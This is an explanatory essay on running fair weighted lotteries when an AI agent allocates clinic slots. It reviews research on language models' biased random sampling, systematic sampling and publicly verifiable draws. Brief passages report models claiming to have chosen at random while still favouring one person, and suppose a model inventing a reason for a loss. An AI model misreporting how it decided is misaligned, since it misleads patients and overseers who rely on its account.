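Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models had descriptions of the patients but not of the person judging them. If people flipped a coin for a random fifth of the pairs, and a model flipped equally often, four in five of the model's flips would be wrong and it would miss four in five of theirs. Still, a clinic couldn't rely on such a model to recognize a close case.

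Han and colleagues had similar trouble when they fine-tuned models on human judgements about dividing several goods. One model learned to give the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Before fine-tuning, models were stricter than people. They usually accepted envy-free shares but often rejected shares that met only weaker standards, which people accepted about half the time. Even GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, showed this pattern. A claimant's agent with such standards might turn down an offer its user would have taken. The study didn't cover need or merit, so it can't show how a model would treat Ana's stronger claim.

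### When the model makes the draw itself

A clinic could choose the weights and ask the model only to pick the winner. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested whether models can follow set probabilities by asking them to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only two of 100 requests. Like Gemini, the seven other models almost never answered "1" when its probability was just under 50% and almost always did when it was just over. Raising a model's temperature setting normally makes its answers more varied, but raising Gemini's to the maximum made essentially no difference.

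The test with three possible answers is most like the clinic's draw. When one answer had a 40% probability and each of the others had less, all five models tested gave the 40% answer nearly every time. An agent told to give Ana a 50% chance, Ben 30% and Cy 20% would therefore probably pick Ana almost every time, in effect following a ranking rule while the clinic believed it was running a weighted lottery.

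The models understood the task. In a problem about assigning genetic data to one of two genes, they correctly worked out that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it. Asking for ten answers at once brought the average closer to the target, but the results were too regular. When told to answer "1" with a probability of 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" in nearly every set of ten, whereas random draws would often produce none, two or three.

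Models also get equal draws wrong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked a model 200 times to make each of several random choices.

| Request | Favourite answer | Share of answers | Share in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 3.8% |
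| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 instead in 52% of its answers. Five other model families also picked particular numbers disproportionately often.

The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make this worse. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that small open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, gave to each number in a range. In all 15 pairs that allowed a comparison, the version trained to follow instructions was further from equal chances than the version without that training. The trained versions almost never gave the first or last number, and they avoided multiples of ten. If a clinic numbered 30 patients and asked such a model for a random number, patients 1, 10, 20 and 30 would have almost no chance of being picked.

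A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also fails to flip a coin fairly. It almost always answered "tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish but leaned towards "heads" in French, according to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). A patient's chances could therefore depend on the language of the clinic's instructions. Like Ben in Henning's example of the biased coin, a patient who lost such a draw would have a good complaint, even if everyone at the clinic had acted in good faith.

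An agent running a lottery has to get its randomness from outside the model. Its statement that it chose at random is weak evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases in which models had to choose between two people and claimed to have done so randomly. Most models still tended to pick the same person after the researchers swapped the order of the two people. Asking a model for a string of random characters to use in the draw doesn't solve the problem either, because *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested favoured some characters.

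### First on the list

The order of the options can also affect a model's choice when nobody has asked it to choose at random. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models recommend one of two similar products. GPT-4o chose the first product listed in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the products were closely matched. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first in about 97%. Both models date from 2024.

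*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position greatly changed how often shopping agents selected it, but that the direction of the bias differed widely between models. Order can also affect which options a model favours when it is asked to choose at random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes models that favoured "up" in a list of five commands, then "left" and "right" after the researchers rearranged the list.

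Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where they ordered meals and hired contractors for customers. The agents ran on models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An allocating agent with the same tendency would allocate goods first come, first served, even if the clinic had announced a different rule.

Models' shopping choices are only indirect evidence of how they choose between patients, but Dickerson and colleagues also tested the effect of describing Patient B before Patient A. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference changed in five of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o's in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. The changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants, a trait the models had no common view on. Order seems to matter most when a model has no firm preference, which is when a clinic would want a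 fair draw.

Suppose a clinic lists its patients alphabetically and its agent picks the first of two equal patients 65% of the time. Ana would then have a 65% chance against Ben at every clinic that used the same list order and the same model. An audit that put Ana first in half of its tests would miss this, because each patient would win half the time. As Buecheler and colleagues point out, even an agent that always picks the first option passes that test.

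### Why varying answers are not a fair draw

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software normally selects each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. An agent's choice of who receives a good can therefore resemble a lottery, but the probabilities come from the model's training and the wording of the request, and nothing ties them to the strength of anyone's claim.

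In one of Dickerson and colleagues' pairs, both patients were 32 and didn't drink, but one had one dependant and the other had two. At the usual temperature, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one dependant 92% of the time. In ten runs at a temperature of zero, it chose that patient 30% of the time. Nobody decided that either figure should be the patient's chance of being chosen, and an engineer could change that chance by adjusting the temperature without knowing that it affected patients.

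In a weighted lottery, the clinic can tell Ben his chance before the draw and explain it. If a model names the winner itself, his chance might be 2% or 60%, and it could change when the clinic reorders its list or updates the model. Models can do better by using code to make the random choice. When Yang and Zhang explicitly asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to do this, the code was correct and the answers came out in the right proportions.

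## How an agent can carry out a weighted lottery

Because language models choose badly at random, a clinic that wants a weighted lottery should have ordinary code make the draw. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Decide who is eligible and close the list.
2. Set the weights before anyone sees the names.
3. Turn the weights into chances.
4. Draw, using a random number from outside the model.
5. Record the list, the chances, the random number and the result.
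6. Tell every claimant the result and what their chance was.
7. If a winner declines, follow a rule set in advance.

Staff have to set the weights before they know who is competing, because small changes to a formula can help a particular person. Otherwise, they could choose how much a month of waiting counts to suit a patient they liked.

*Fair Allocation at COVID-19 Mass Vaccination Sites* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2021) proposed weights that nobody at a vaccination site could adjust in this way. The weights came from public Covid-19 death rates, which in Chicago ranged from 27 to 324 per 100,000 residents across postcode areas. People from an area with 10.7 times the baseline risk would get 11 tickets each. Rounding makes little difference in that case, but people with 1.4 and 1.6 times the baseline risk would get one ticket and two tickets respectively. Code can use the decimals instead.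 Parker and colleagues add that the University of Chicago's experience suggests a weighted lottery costs almost nothing to run, though contacting the winners needs continuing funds.

### Why two slots are harder than one

If the clinic fills two slots by removing the first winner's tickets and drawing again, Ana, Ben and Cy have chances of about 84%, 68% and 49%. Chances proportional to their claims would be 100%, 60% and 40%, double their chances of a single slot.

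Drawing one name after another gives Ana a lower chance than her weight calls for, because she can win only once. Half the time she wins the first slot, and Ben and Cy then compete for the other without her. Yu (2010) proved in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* that this method always makes chances more equal than the weights, and increasingly so as the number of winners grows. With three slots, for example, all three patients would be certain of a visit.

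Programmers can easily miss this. The standard sampling function in R, a programming language for statistics, draws one name after another. *Sampling without replacement with unequal probabilities* (freerangestats.info, 2024) describes a statistician's surprise on learning that the function's results don't match the weights. In a test in *A Note on R Function base::sample()* (larryzhangnz.netlify.app), the intended chances were 100%, 75% and 25%, but the function produced 87%, 80% and 33%. An agent that wrote its own code for a two-slot draw could make the same mistake, and nobody could detect it from a single result.

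Jain and colleagues define a weighted lottery as a series of single draws, which meets their two conditions for fairness. But the proportional version matches the claims better and has a higher expected benefit, 7.6 compared with 7.2 for single draws. The ranking rule has an expected benefit of 8.

### Systematic sampling

Statistical offices have long had a method that gives exactly proportional chances. They use it to choose, for example, which towns to survey, with larger towns more likely to be picked. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, worked out much of the theory. Van Berkel and Vondenhoff (2026), in *Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling*, set out the steps, which for the clinic would be:

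1. Put the patients in random order, such as Ben, Ana, Cy.
2. Give each patient a stretch of a line as long as their weight. Ben has 0 to 3, Ana 3 to 8 and Cy 8 to 10.
3. Divide the length of the line by the number of slots. Here that is 10 ÷ 2, so the spacing is 5.
4. Pick a random starting point between 0 and 5. Mark that point and the point 5 further along.
5. Give a slot to each patient whose stretch contains a mark.

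If the starting point is 1.7, the marks fall at 1.7 and 6.7, and Ben and Ana win. If it is 3.6, they fall at 3.6 and 8.6, and Ana and Cy win. Ana always wins a slot. Ben wins the other if the starting point is 3 or lower, which happens 60% of the time, and Cy wins it the remaining 40%. With these weights, the method is equivalent to a partial lottery that gives Ana one slot and holds a 60–40 draw for the other.

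The random order affects which patients can win together. Suppose four patients with equal claims want two slots, and the clinic lists them alphabetically. The marks can then fall only on the first and third patients or on the second and fourth. Each patient has a 50% chance, but a husband and wife next to each other on the list could never both win. Shuffling the list first gives every pair the same chance of winning together.

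The clinic can use an existing R function for this, described in *Random systematic sampling*. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (Berger and Tillé, 2009) counts more than 50 published methods for drawing with unequal chances.

### When a proportional chance exceeds 100%

If the weights were 6, 3 and 1, Ana's proportional chance of getting one of the two slots would be 120%. Her stretch of the line would be longer than the spacing between the marks, so both marks would land in it one time in five, and one slot would go to waste because she can't use two. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, warns that systematic sampling can select the same unit more than once.

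Berger and Tillé give the standard remedy, which is to cap the chance at 100% and share the remaining places among everyone else in proportion to their weights. Ana gets a slot, and Ben and Cy have chances of 75% and 25% for the other. Sometimes the code has to repeat the step. With three slots and weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1, the first patient's calculated chance is 150%, so that patient gets a slot. The second patient's chance of getting one of the other two is then 120%, so that patient gets one as well.

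| Weights | Method for two slots | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | One name after another | 84% | 68% | 49% |
| 5, 3, 2 | Systematic sampling | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 6, 3, 1 | One name after another | 92% | 78% | 29% |
| 6, 3, 1 | Systematic sampling with a cap | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The cap departs from strict proportion, since Ana's claim is twice as strong as Ben's but her chance is only a third higher. To keep the ratio of 6 to 3 to 1, the clinic would have to set the chances at 100%, 50% and 17% and leave the second slot empty one time in three. On Broome's theory, strict proportion would be fairer but usually not worth the wasted slots.

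### Patients who arrive one at a time

A hospital with a few courses of a Covid-19 drug couldn't wait for a complete list of patients, because they needed treatment as they came in. Pennsylvania told its hospitals to divide the number of courses by the number of eligible patients they expected before the next delivery. If a hospital had 25 courses and expected 100 patients, the basic chance was 25%, which it then adjusted for some groups.

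| Patient | Multiplier | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| General community | 1 | 25% |
| From a disadvantaged area, or an essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Both of these | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die of another condition within a year | 0.5 | 13% |

For each patient, a random number generator produces a number from 1 to 100. An essential worker gets the drug if the number is 31 or lower. Two staff members witness the draw and record the number and the threshold. Each patient enters only once, however long they stay, because if the hospital drew again every day, a patient with a 25% chance would have a 68% chance of winning within four days.

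With these multipliers, the expected number of winners can exceed the number of courses of the drug. If 40 of the 100 patients were essential workers and the rest had no adjustment, the hospital could expect 27.5 winners for 25 courses. It should instead divide the 25 courses by the total weight of 110 (60 + 40 × 1.25). The basic chance is then 22.7%, and an essential worker's is 28.4%.

Even with a perfect forecast, the number of winners varies because each patient's draw is separate. If 100 patients each have a 25% chance, there is about a 45% chance that more than 25 will win. The hospital therefore needs a small reserve of courses or a way to adjust later patients' chances.

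The instructions allow hospitals to recalculate the chances when their forecasts change. Suppose 40 patients have come in and ten have won courses, which leaves 15. The hospital had expected 60 more patients but now expects 80. If it kept the chance at 25%, it would need about 20 courses and would probably run out before the last patients came in. If it recalculates, everyone still to come has a chance of about 19%. That is lower than the earlier patients had, for a reason unrelated to anyone's claim, but it is better than leaving the last patients with no chance.

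Hospitals are to hold a new draw only after an abrupt, significant change in supply. A new draw makes sense after a large delivery, since patients who lost when the drug was scarce would otherwise be worse off than those admitted the next day. Without this limit, staff could use any small change in supply as an excuse to draw again.

*Sequential Unequal Probability Sampling For Stream Population* (Panahbehagh, Jauslin and Tillé, 2021) describes a way to decide each case on arrival and still keep the number of winners fixed. Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment for the next four patients, who have equal claims. The first patient has a 25% chance of getting it. If no one has won yet, the second has a 33% chance, the third 50% and the fourth 100%. Before the first draw, each place in line has a 25% chance.

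The drawback is that later results become predictable. A doctor who knew that three patients had lost could send a favoured patient next. The hospital could hide the results from referring doctors. It could instead spread several courses over a larger group, but it would then have to forecast further ahead.

### A draw that outsiders can check

If the clinic uses a private random number generator, someone there who wants Cy to win can keep drawing until Cy's name comes up and record only the last draw. Cy's chance is 20% with one draw, 67% with up to five and 89% with up to ten. *The source of randomness needs to be generated independently* describes this problem and proposes a public number that the organiser can't influence.

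The remedy relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that works like a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The clinic could proceed as follows:

1. It closes the list and replaces each name with a code number. It publishes a hash of the list, the weights and the rules for the draw.
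2. At the same time, it names a public source of random numbers and says which future value it will use.
3. When that value appears, the clinic's code combines it with the slot's reference number and hashes the result. The code treats the hash as a large number, divides it by 10 and keeps the remainder. Ana wins on 0 to 4, Ben on 5 to 7 and Cy on 8 or 9.
4. The clinic publishes the coded list so that anyone can check it against the first hash and repeat the calculation.

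Suppose the remainder is 3, so Ana wins. Running the code again gives the same result. To make Cy win, someone would have to change the list, the weights or the rules, or use a different random value. In the first case, the published hash would no longer match. In the second, anyone could see that the value wasn't the one the clinic had named.

If the list is short, an outsider could guess its contents, hash each guess and look for a match. To prevent this, the clinic should add a long secret string to the list before hashing it and reveal the string afterwards. The reference number should also identify the clinic, so that clinics using the same public value still make independent draws.

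The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a similar method to choose the ten voting members of its nominations committee. Eastlake's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2004) set out the method. For the July 2026 draw, the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four public lotteries in advance, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) then listed the winning numbers and every hash. Dividing the first hash by 168, the number of volunteers, leaves a remainder of 20, which corresponds to the 21st name because the count starts at zero. Nobody challenged the result of the first round. The IETF's draw is an equal lottery, but a clinic could use the same method with tickets in place of names.

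The list must close before any of the random numbers appear. If one more person had joined the IETF's list, the code would have divided by 169 and picked different people, so anyone who knew the numbers could have changed the result by adding a name. After volunteers raised concerns about timing in 2025, the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved all the lottery dates past the deadline for disputing the list.

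A clinic could use a random number service instead of public lotteries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Colorado Boulder run CURBy, which generates random numbers from measurements of pairs of photons. NIST suggests public lotteries as one use for it. In its first 40 days, CURBy produced a number in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, so a clinic should say in advance what it will do if none appears. CURBy publishes its numbers daily, which may be too slow for allocating a slot that same afternoon.

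A public value prevents repeated draws but not every kind of cheating. Staff could publish hashes of several lists and later reveal only the one that gave the result they wanted. They could also cancel the slot whenever they disliked the winner. To prevent both, the clinic should publish exactly one hash for each slot and account for every slot, including those it withdraws. False weights and invented patients are harder to detect, because the hash shows only that nobody changed the list later. Patients can check their own weights, but someone with access to the medical records has to check the rest.

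Public House already sells software that does part of this. For each lottery draw, it records the ranked result, an outside random number and a fingerprint of the entry list. The company says these records reduce disputes, but it has a commercial interest in that claim.

### When someone declines or should not have won

A winner may decline the slot or prove ineligible. To handle these cases, the draft revision of the method in Eastlake (2024) has the code produce a longer list of names than the committee needs. If a winner is ineligible, the chair skips to the next name. The ineligible person stays on the original list of candidates, because removing a name would change who else had won.

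Refusals are more complicated if the order is public. If Ben wins and everyone knows that Cy is next, Ben can in effect give or sell Cy the slot by declining it. Eastlake offers an optional fresh draw after a refusal. Before the main draw, the organiser picks a secret number and publishes its hash. After a refusal, the organiser reveals the number, and the code combines it with the original public values to pick a replacement. Outsiders can't predict the replacement, and the organiser can't change the number undetected because a different one wouldn't match the hash. For a clinic, the simplest version is to draw again among the patients who lost, with the same weights. If Ana declines, Ben has a 60% chance and Cy has 40%.

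The lottery also needs a rule for people who were wrongly left off the list. Eastlake would automatically reject complaints made after the deadline, even if the delay wasn't the person's fault. According to *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (Overeinder, 2025), the IETF would choose new sources and delay the draw if a valid complaint came in after the first random numbers had appeared. The IETF's rule suits a clinic better when the clinic made the mistake, as long as nobody knows the result yet.

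### What the model, the code and the staff should do

Before the draw, a language model can read referral letters, find the date each patient joined the list, and ask patients which appointments they could attend. It should record where it found each fact, because an error in a date changes a patient's chance just as an error in the code does.

The clinic should use the same tested program for every draw, because an agent that wrote a new program for each slot could introduce a new mistake each time. The program should accept one closed list for each slot and block a second draw with different inputs. The agent can start the draw but can't choose the random value or change the result.

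People should decide which reasons count and how much, approve the list of eligible patients and hear appeals.

The model can then explain the result, using only the program's record. It could tell Ben that his claim counted for 3 of the 10 points, which gave him a 30% chance, and that he needed a 5, 6 or 7 but the draw produced a 3. Without the record, it might invent a more familiar reason, such as that Ana's case was more urgent. That would be misleading, because Ben could have won with the same claim.

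Some clinics are legally required to explain their agent's decisions. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision if software alone made it and it affects them significantly. In many such cases they can also ask for a person to review it, and the rules for health data are stricter. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can count as a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it, so a clinic might still have these duties even if it calls its agent's choice a recommendation. In 2025 the court added that the explanation must describe the procedure actually used in terms the person can understand, and that a complex formula isn't enough. These rules may not cover missing a slightly earlier appointment, but they would almost certainly cover missing a transplant. The United States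 has no general federal law like this, although lenders there must give rejected applicants specific reasons.

An appeal can succeed without showing that the patient should have won. Suppose Ben loses, and a doctor then finds that his weight should have been 5. His chance should have been 5 in 12, or about 42%, but it was only 30%. The clinic could give him a one-in-six chance of the next slot before it holds the usual draw. Because he had a 70% chance of losing the first draw, a one-in-six chance after a loss adds the missing 12 percentage points. Giving him the next slot outright would overcompensate him. Even the smaller remedy would lower the other patients' chances in the next draw, so the clinic has a good reason to let people check their weights before it closes the list.
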